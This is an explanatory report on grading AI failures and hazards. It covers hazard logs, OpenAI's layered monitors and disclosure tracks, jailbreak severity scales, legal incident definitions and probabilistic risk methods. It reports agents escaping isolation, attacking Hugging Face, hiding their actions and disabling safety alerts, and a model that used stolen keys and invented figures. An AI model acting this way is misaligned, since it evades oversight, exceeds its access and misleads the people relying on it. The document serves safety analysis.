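Feakins and colleagues criticise what they call alignment safety cases, which frontier developers and researchers close to them have proposed. Safety engineers begin by describing the system and its context and identifying its hazards, whereas alignment safety cases concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer or helps someone build a weapon. Feakins and colleagues object that the choice of hazards is inconsistent. For example, safety researchers already regard a model that has learned the wrong goal as a hazard, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it counts only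 once the damage could reach billions of dollars, and who decides. They don't quite say that these cases lack any systematic search for hazards, which is closer to Mylius's complaint.

There are reasons to start with catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some writers leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users, to keep the analysis focused. They also note that a threat to human existence would seem to have infinite severity, so even a tiny chance of it could outweigh every other listed hazard. And if Khlaaf is right, nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose model anyway.

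These reasons justify spending most of the effort on catastrophes, but not skipping a broad search for hazards. A developer can list hazards broadly, set most of them aside and record why. A reviewer can then challenge a particular exclusion, which is much harder if the hazard was never listed. The case for a broad search is also stronger for a product like the refund agent, whose users and tools the developer knows.

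Feakins and colleagues' example starts with two hazards they chose, deceptive models and help with weapons. They describe these as two of many and use them to show how an argument is structured, so the example is not evidence that a fuller search would be practical.

### A hazard log that someone else can check

A hazard log records a system's hazards and what the organisation is doing about them. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep one because they already publish test results and system cards, which summarise a model's risks and safeguards. Developers would still need to reorganise those documents around individual hazards.

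An entry such as "privacy breach, minor, filter in place" is too vague for a reviewer to assess. A better entry for the address hazard might read as follows (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry | How another person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent assumes that anyone who logs in may see everything in the account | Read the agent's instructions and run test conversations |
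| System state | The agent has shown a customer's new address to a former partner | Confirm that the account-data tool returns addresses |
| Affected parties | The customer and anyone living with them | Ask a domestic violence charity who else is at risk |
| Credible worst case | The former partner finds the customer and kills them | Look for similar cases outside AI |
| Severity class | Catastrophic, as a death is in category 1 of Khlaaf's scale | Compare the worst case with the scale |
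| Safeguards counted | A separate filter removes addresses from replies; it missed 3 of 2,000 in trials. It counts towards likelihood only | Repeat the trials and confirm that the filter is running |
| Owner | The head of customer accounts, who can switch off the account-data tool | Ask her whether she has accepted the remaining risk |
| Trigger for review | A new model or tool, a change to the filter, any wrongly disclosed address, or six months since the last review | Compare the date of the entry with the record of changes |

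Most disclosures would do far less harm than this, so the worst case has its own row to show reviewers which outcome the class refers to. The entry does not list the agent's instruction to protect private information as a safeguard. The hazard arises because the agent misjudges what is private, and the same misjudgement could defeat the instruction.

The owner needs to be named in the log and have the authority to act. According to Feakins and colleagues, the owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) offers some help with finding the right person. It lists common root causes of AI problems, such as biased training data, and notes when each one arises and whether it concerns the AI software or its wider use. Developers can generally deal with problems in the software, but problems in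 its use also need people who know the field.

If an AI tool helped write the log, the entry should also record which version the team used. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest possible causes of accidents, and warned that this can skew which causes analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards that include unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

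Feakins and colleagues put removing a hazard ahead of reducing its risk, and the shop may be able to remove the address hazard. A refund to the original card doesn't require an address, so the shop could stop the account-data tool from returning one. The team should then mark the entry as closed, with the reason, and keep it in the log. If someone later wants the agent to change delivery addresses, the entry will show why the agent lost access to them.

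## How do developers grade failures that have already happened?

After a failure, an assessor can grade the harm it caused or the harm it could have caused. Actual harm is easier to check, because someone can count the injured and add up the losses. Possible harm is more useful for deciding what to fix, but the assessor has to judge what would have happened next. AI developers do both, and they don't always make clear which they are grading.

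### One near miss, two grades

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The breach does not appear to have harmed anyone outside the company.

On the US military's severity scale, the class depends heavily on which kind of harm the assessor grades.

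| | Harm done | Harm that could have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Event graded | A model was briefly online | The model stays online unnoticed and breaks into another company's systems |
| Evidence needed | Logs and the cost of the response | The same, plus a judgement about what the model would have done next |
| Class, if nobody is injured | Negligible, if the loss was under $100,000 | Critical from $1 million, catastrophic from $10 million |

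The break-in is plausible, since other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The pause suggests that OpenAI acted on the possible harm and did not consider the event negligible.

To grade possible harm, the assessor has to decide which safeguards to ignore. If the monitoring works, the model gets a few minutes online. If the monitoring fails, there may be a break-in, and if every safeguard fails, almost any outcome is imaginable. A reasonable compromise is to ignore the safeguard that happened to work and record separately how often it would fail.

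Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring misses one escape in 20, one missed escape in ten leads to a break-in, and a break-in costs $10 million. One escape in 200 then leads to a break-in, and the average loss per escape is $50,000. An assessor who graded the average loss would write "negligible", the same class as for the harm that actually occurred. An entry of "catastrophic, one escape in 200" has the same average loss but shows what the monitoring is preventing.

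Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. Microsoft's examples include unauthorised access, so an incident can count before anyone has lost money.

### What OpenAI knew about Hugging Face, and when

The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test of hacking skills. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* summarises OpenAI's report of 26 August. Agents running on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials there. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. The Tribune reports that the agents also reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database, and The Korea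 Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that they tried to hide what they had done.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
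| 16 September | OpenAI says which investigation track the incident would have fallen under |
| 29 October | OpenAI publishes a replay of the incident with its new monitors running |

For a week after the attack, OpenAI could not have graded it, because it did not know its own agents were involved. For this reason, developers who grade failures by the harm done tend to do so late, and they can raise the grade as investigators learn more.

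The delay was partly due to how OpenAI had earlier classified its work by risk. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered its highest-risk work, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. The evaluation that led to the attack was outside that coverage, and Diario TI reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active there. OpenAI had in effect ranked this kind of work too low, and so did not have the monitoring in place that could have shown the ranking was wrong.

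In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, which seems likely if they had acted on the alert. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and, as Diario TI points out, has published no independent validation. It also built the new system after studying this incident, so the replay is a weaker test than a new kind of escape would be. The September near miss is better evidence because it happened live.

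### How OpenAI ranks its agents' behaviour

OpenAI's August 2026 rules rank alerts by how quickly someone must act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check for break-ins, stolen data, deliberate damage and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to send any alert within half an hour.

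If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If everyone keeps to these limits, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detects a concern. That response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face, but it might be too slow for a faster attack.

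The best part of these rules is that teams have to treat an unresolved alert as real, much as carmakers have to choose the higher severity rating when there is reasonable doubt. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, and false alarms can interrupt research.

In October, OpenAI described four layers of checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that lightweight classifiers screen activity first and flag possible concerns. A random 5% of the activity they pass also gets further review, in case they missed something. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the second layer, where an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In sensitive work,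 a final automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that require intervention, such as an escape, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. This division is sensible because an agent's lie about a small mistake may not need an immediate response but could still reveal something serious about the model.

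Grading only the harm done could understate the severity of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that, during two internal coding tasks, agents weakened and turned off alerts in a system that monitors models for misbehaviour. The incident affected nobody outside the company, so its grade for harm would be close to zero. But aviation engineers class the loss of a failure warning as at least "major" unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, because the next failure may go unnoticed. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

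### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

OpenAI sorts incidents again when it decides what to tell the public. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, the company set out a process for disclosing misalignment and released six reports. Any employee can flag an incident. Investigators then establish what happened, what is still unknown and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. They place the case in one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives the deadlines.

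| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed timetable |

The Korea Times reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have fallen under the Large Investigation track, the highest of three. The tracks measure how much work remains, not how severe the incident was, so a deadly failure with an obvious cause could be ready for disclosure and rank below a harmless one that nobody understands. Complex incidents have no deadline, though they will often be the ones outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI has a reason for this, since early publication could expose a third party that has not yet fixed its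 systems, but a deadline for a short first notice would not require it to publish the details.

The six cases show how much a grade can depend on whether it measures actual or potential harm. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a user asked a model for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, still failed to find the figures and then invented them. The harm done may have been slight, but if an investor had relied on the figures, the loss could have been large. Although each report is supposed to cover any harm that occurred, a reader would also need to know what harm OpenAI thought could have followed.

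At OpenAI, senior safety and alignment staff decide whether a flagged incident needs further investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure. Until then, OpenAI could treat two similar incidents differently without outsiders being able to tell why. OpenAI also warns that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so an assessor can use them to judge severity but not likelihood.

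### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to bypass its safeguards. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

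Assessors score each of four components from 0 to 3. The first two in the table concern the jailbreak's severity, and the last two concern its likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use it.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do no more than with existing models or tools | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
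| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated result with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor combines the severity and likelihood scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating.

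The ceiling is necessary because totals alone can rank a harmless jailbreak above a powerful one. A famous jailbreak that works everywhere and that any novice can use, but that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A jailbreak that removed nearly all the effect of a model's safeguards for a narrow set of tasks, and was fairly hard to find and use, might score 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The floor deals with the opposite error, in which a very powerful jailbreak gets a low rating because few people know about it yet.

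For a more ordinary case, suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that makes an attacker clearly more capable than existing tools do, but only for one kind of task. The jailbreak needs some steering and took the researcher weeks to find. An assessor might score it like this.

| | When reported | After someone publishes it | After free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
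| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total before the floor and ceiling | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The first and last columns have equal totals, but the ceiling limits the last jailbreak's rating because that jailbreak has no capability gain. A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings, though it may still be harmful.

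In the last column, a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028, because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak scores lower, even if an attack using it would do as much damage as before. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also includes a test of whether a harm is new, but it uses a fixed baseline of what people could do in 2021.

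A moving baseline helps developers decide which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere won't stop many attacks. It is less useful for judging whether AI is becoming safer. If every developer's safeguards got worse together, each new jailbreak would add less, and the ratings would fall. A rating therefore needs a date and a note of which tools the assessor used for comparison.

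Anthropic published a similar draft in July. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and uses nearly the same four components. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level is five times as serious as the last, a jailbreak classed two levels too low is 25 times as serious as a jailbreak at its assigned level.

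Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline moves. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would score high for capability gain. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's draft has one rule that deals directly with grading too low. The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and jailbreaks that are worse in combination than alone. A developer under pressure could still give low scores at the start, but it couldn't lower the level once the scores were added up.

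Both scales grade a jailbreak by the harm an attacker could do with it, whether or not anyone has used it. Neither is designed for an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### Legal categories, and one incident on several scales

California's SB 53 requires developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
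- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

The first three require actual harm. The fourth covers a near miss, though only if it involves deception.

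The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, but it generally excludes near misses.

The next table applies these schemes to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI named the Large Investigation track, but the other entries are estimates based on the published facts.

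| Scheme | What it mainly grades | Likely result for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Harm | Depends on the financial loss, as no injuries are known |
| OpenAI's August alert rules | Urgency | Highest: escalate, and pause unless the alert is false |
| OpenAI's disclosure tracks | Investigation still needed | Large Investigation |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework and CJS | What a jailbreak offers an attacker | No rating, as the agents acted without an attacker |
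| SB 53 | Actual harm, and some deception | Possibly a critical safety incident, under the fourth category |
| EU AI Act | Actual harm | Probably not a serious incident, unless the damage counts as serious harm to property |

The SB 53 result is the most debatable. The agents tried to hide their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company. But a regulator would also have to decide whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and competent lawyers could disagree about both.

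OpenAI argues that differences like these make it harder for countries to compare risks. In a September policy proposal, it called on the US to lead work on international technical standards, which could include common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents, according to NDTV Profit. AI safety institutes and other technical bodies would work together on benchmarks and risk assessments. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release.

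Common severity levels would help most if they rated actual and possible harm separately. A single rating based on actual harm could place a near miss below a minor outage that cost some money, while one based on possible harm could lead to so many reports of imagined catastrophes that a regulator stopped reading them. Rating both would take little extra work, because an investigator has to consider both anyway.

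### Would two assessors give the same grade?

Even a shared scale helps only if people apply it in roughly the same way. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings because information about the incidents is incomplete and uncertain. A developer knows far more about its own incidents than a curator working from public accounts, so its staff might agree more often. But because they share an employer and assumptions, they can also agree on the wrong class. Boeing's pilots, for instance, agreed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one.

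A scale with several components can magnify small disagreements. Suppose two trained assessors use the Jailbreak Rating Framework and give the same score on any one component 80% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they match on all four components only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They will often still reach the same final rating, because different scores can add up to similar totals. Disagreements about capability gain matter most because that score limits the whole rating. They are also hard to settle, since both assessors need to know what every competing tool can do.

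Vei and colleagues would rank harms by severity instead of giving them precise numbers. They report that their rankings of types of harm stayed stable when they added noise to the ratings. Ranking helps an organisation decide what to work on first, but it doesn't determine how often a failure can be allowed to happen. The worst of ten incidents could still be minor, so a safety case needs severity classes with fixed meanings.

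Some disagreements over severity reflect interests more than judgement. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, set their own timetables for fixing safeguards, and give no guarantee that they will act. The companies may sometimes be right, since researchers have reasons to think the jailbreaks they find are important. But a company also reduces its own work when it lowers a grade, and a researcher who disagrees has nobody else to appeal to.

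AI models now do some of this grading too. In OpenAI's monitoring system, models decide which events reach a person, so a grade that is too low at an early layer can mean that no person reviews the event. The random 5% sample provides some protection, but only for activity that goes through the initial screening. If the screening misses a single serious event, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it as well. For ten such events, the chance that the sample misses all of them is still about 60% (0.95¹⁰), assuming the selections are independent. The sample is therefore better at revealing a type of event that the screening often misses than at catching a rare catastrophe. The replay of the Hugging Face incident showed that the monitors could detect one known attack, but not that they could grade many ambiguous events consistently.

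## How can a fixed severity class be applied to a system whose behaviour varies?

The severity of an AI mistake depends on the setting, as the payment and ambulance examples showed. When thousands of organisations use the same coding agent, no single severity class can describe every unauthorised change it makes.

When a system's behaviour varies, developers can apply a severity class to the outcome of a failure instead of the failure itself. The class definitions stay fixed, and each failure gets a probability for every class.

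### A probability for each class

Three figures give the expected number of events in a class:

expected events in class *k* = number of uses × probability of failure per use × probability of class *k* given a failure

Suppose the agent does one million tasks a day and changes a setting without asking in one in 10,000 of them (these numbers are invented). It then fails 100 times a day. If one failure in a million is catastrophic, the developer should expect 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 catastrophes a day, or about 0.04 a year. The next table adds the other classes on the US military's scale and assumes no safeguards.

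| Class | Share of failures | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Nearly all | About 36,500 |
| Marginal | 1 in 10,000 | 3.65 |
| Critical | 1 in 100,000 | 0.365 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0365 |

An assessor who had to choose one class would write "negligible" if they based it on the most likely outcome, but "catastrophic" if they based it on the credible worst case, as aviation engineers generally do.

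An average would hide rare catastrophes, such as the model escaping onto the internet in the earlier example. If one failure in a million costs $20 million and the rest cost nothing, the average is $20, a negligible loss on the military scale.

The worst-case rule suits an aircraft part, which does one job, but it is harder to use for a general-purpose model, because almost any mistake could kill someone somewhere. A wrong date in a memo is harmless in most offices but could delay an operation in a hospital. If every failure goes into the top class, the class no longer helps developers decide which to work on first. The expected numbers do help, because a wrong date presumably kills far less often than a stopped ambulance service. A developer could use the worst case to decide how thoroughly to analyse a failure, then set a limit for each class and require the failure to stay within every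 limit.

The probability of each class depends on who uses the agent. The figure of one in a million could arise if one failure in 10,000 happens at an emergency service, and one in 100 of those stops dispatch for long enough to kill someone. If emergency services then adopt the agent widely and their share of failures rises to one in 1,000, the developer should expect 0.365 catastrophes a year, or more than one every three years. The agent's failure rate in tests would stay the same, because the model has not changed.

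The unit of measurement also matters, so a reviewer needs the yearly total across all users as well as the rate per task. The agent's original rate of catastrophe is 0.0001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹⁰ per task, a tenth of the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But the agent does 365 million tasks a year, which gives an expected 0.0365 catastrophes a year. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example flies only 3 million hours a year, so a catastrophic failure condition at the aviation limit would occur 0.003 times a year, about a twelfth as often.

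The formula also needs probabilities that a developer may struggle to find, and for some failures the severities in the table may be hard to estimate too. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It says the severity of losing control of an AI system seems difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

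### Safeguards in an event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong, called an initiating event, and splits at each safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path through the tree to find how often that path occurs. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives examples of initiating events for AI, including a mistake about important information, extra training that changes a model's behaviour, and a sudden jump in ability.

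The coding agent makes 0.0365 changes a year that would kill people if nothing stopped them. Suppose the developer adds three safeguards. A reviewing model checks each change before it takes effect and misses one dangerous change in 100. A monitoring model watches the running service and reverses harmful changes, but also misses one in 100. If both miss a change, an engineer on call restores dispatch in time in half the cases.

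If the safeguards fail independently, all three fail 0.0365 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000018 times a year, or about once in 550,000 years. The company in the earlier ambulance example tolerated one catastrophe in 100,000 years, so the agent would pass comfortably.

If the reviewing and monitoring models are copies of the same model, and half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss a dangerous change about 0.5% of the time instead of 0.01%.

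| What happens | Independent safeguards | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model blocks the change | Once in 28 years | Once in 28 years |
| The reviewing model misses it and the monitoring model reverses it | Once in 2,800 years | Once in 5,500 years |
| Both models miss it and the engineer restores dispatch in time | Once in 550,000 years | Once in 11,000 years |
| All three safeguards fail and people die | Once in 550,000 years | Once in 11,000 years |

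The shared cause makes deaths about 50 times as frequent, and the agent now exceeds the limit ninefold. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this, because each still misses one dangerous change in 100. The developer has to test both models on the same changes and count how many both miss.

The coding agent may share the blind spot. If testers measure the reviewing model's miss rate by planting their own errors, the result may be too low, because the errors the model meets in live work are ones that a similar model has already judged harmless.

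### Why copies of one model can fail together

Copies of a model share its mistakes, much as copies of ordinary software do, because they have the same weights and often the same instructions. Their answers are partly random, so they won't all fail on the same task. But if one copy consistently misinterprets what a setting does, the others probably will too, and an update that introduces a mistake can reach every copy within hours.

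The formula still gives the right average when failures cluster, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are independent. But the severity class of a single failure may be wrong for a batch. An average of 100 failures a day could mean 100 every day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. If each failure costs $2,000, a single failure is negligible, but 10,000 in one day cost $20 million. If they all came from one update, an assessor would have good reason to treat them as a single catastrophic event.

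Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call this effect "correlation". It covers harmful events that emerge when many users or copies make related decisions, and that don't show up in tests of single components or of accuracy. In their example, healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same diagnostic bias, which systematically disadvantages one group of patients across all the providers. They say assessors still need methods for modelling failures correlated across several AI systems, because current approaches often cover one system at a time.

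### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Event trees are one tool of probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to identify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and to estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI.

The traditional method needs adapting because it relies heavily on known failure rates for parts such as pumps and breakers. Analysts can't easily break a modern AI model down into such parts, and the model may fail in ways that nobody put in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use broad bands for severity and likelihood instead of exact figures. An assessor writes scenarios for each item on a list that covers the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the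 areas of life it could affect. The assessor then rates the scenarios, and a spreadsheet looks up the risk level for each one.

The severity scale has six levels. Deaths and financial losses are the easiest harms to compare, but the scale also covers job losses, environmental damage and political effects.

| Severity level | Deaths, from | Damage, from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
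| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Wisakanto and colleagues made the steps between levels grow from about twentyfold to more than a hundredfold to reflect how AI harms can cascade through society. The scale seems to contain two errors. Level 4 starts at $40 billion, but the first three levels equate one death with $10 million, which would put the start at $400 billion. One of the paper's examples of a devastating harm is a loss of $500 billion. Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, far below the 12 million for level 4. An assessor who relied on either figure could choose the wrong level.

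The likelihood scale rates the chance of an outcome over a set period, such as a year. Level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. Level 0 covers chances of 1 in a trillion or less, so an outcome with a chance of 1 in 10 billion has no level.

Wisakanto and colleagues divide the risk pathway, the route from a system to a harm, into six elements. Their example is an assistant that leaks private data after someone corrupts the documents it consults, but they don't give numbers. The stopped ambulance service can serve as a worked example.

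| Element | In the ambulance example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect (an ability, knowledge or access that the system has) | The agent can change settings on live systems |
| Hazard close to the source | The agent changes a setting without asking |
| Intermediate steps | Both models miss the change, and the engineer doesn't restore dispatch in time |
| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | Correlation, as several services run the same agent |
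| Hazard close to the harm | The emergency response fails |
| Terminal aspect (where people feel the harm) | People's lives and health |

The assessor estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplies them. With the shared blind spot, that gives 0.0365 × 0.005 × 0.5, or about a 1 in 11,000 chance of deaths in a year. The number of deaths could vary widely, so the assessor can give the scenario several pairs of severity and likelihood. For example, 70% of these catastrophes might kill fewer than 20 people, 10% might kill between 20 and 699, and 20% might stop several services at once and kill 700 or more.

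| Deaths | Chance in a year | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 to 699 | 1 in 110,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 700 or more | 1 in 55,000 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The spreadsheet summarises a group of scenarios by showing their highest risk level, not the average. If the three outcomes were separate scenarios, the summary would show 3, although their average would be below 2. Similarly, when team members' independent estimates differ, they compare their reasons and record the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. This makes it harder for a team to average away one member's well-founded worry.

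A risk level of 3 doesn't determine whether to release the agent, because the framework lets whoever makes that decision set the acceptable level. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the estimates are subjective and that other assessors may not reproduce them exactly. The method mainly helps reviewers by giving each step its own number and reason. A reviewer who doubts that the two models share a blind spot only half the time can change that figure and recalculate the result.

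There is little evidence yet of how well this works in practice. In 2025, the workbook that implements the method was an early test version, and PRA for AI listed a detailed case study of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) as a future addition.

### Cox's objection to risk matrices

The table that turns severity and likelihood into a risk level is a risk matrix, like the one in the US military's standard. Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than random guessing, an objection described in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015).

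Cox used a two-by-two grid. Suppose probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales ranks "low", one that is high on both ranks "high", and the others rank "medium". The true size of a risk is probability × consequence. Cox then considered risks whose probability equals a constant minus their consequence, so that more severe risks are less probable. With a constant of 0.75, these risks include the following.

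| Consequence | Probability | True size | Rank in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every risk with a consequence between 0.25 and 0.5 ranks "low" but has a true size of at least 0.125. Every other risk ranks "medium" but is smaller than 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a "medium" or a "low" risk was larger would therefore always be wrong, and would do better by flipping a coin, which would be right half the time.

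Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations work to prevent the most serious harms, so those harms tend to be rare. The coding agent fits this pattern, with tens of thousands of negligible failures a year and very few catastrophes.

Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, lists several of Cox's other objections, including that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. In a fuller reply, Talbot quotes Cox's estimate that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

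Some organisations number the bands on the severity and likelihood scales and multiply the numbers, which adds another error. Wolters Kluwer gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, in which a remote, hazardous event scores twice as high as an improbable, major one. The numbers only show the order of the bands, so a doubled score doesn't mean twice the risk. On the US Federal Aviation Administration's scale, a hazardous failure has to be 100 times rarer than a major one.

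Wisakanto and colleagues' table can also rank a risk with fewer expected deaths above one with more. A 1 in 120 chance of 36,000 deaths, or 300 expected deaths, gets risk level 5. A 1 in 50 million chance of 500 million deaths, or 10 expected deaths, gets risk level 6. This could be deliberate, since many people would give extra weight to a disaster that could end civilisation. If so, the table contains a value judgement that an assessor might mistake for the result of a calculation.

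### The case for matrices, and some repairs

Talbot values risk matrices because they produce timely results in a workshop and show complicated information concisely. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that similarly describes matrices as relatively easy to use and good for quick ranking. The standard also warns that ratings tend to vary between people, and that users cannot add up several low risks to see whether they amount to a medium one.

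Vatanpour and colleagues also tested Cox's objection on real data. For 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, they estimated how common each was and judged its severity. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still separated medium risks from low ones correctly. It put risks that differed a thousandfold into the "low" category, but a reversal appeared only after they added four hypothetical infections that fitted the trend. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The test was small and relied on judged severities, but it suggests that the worst case in Cox's theory may be uncommon in practice.

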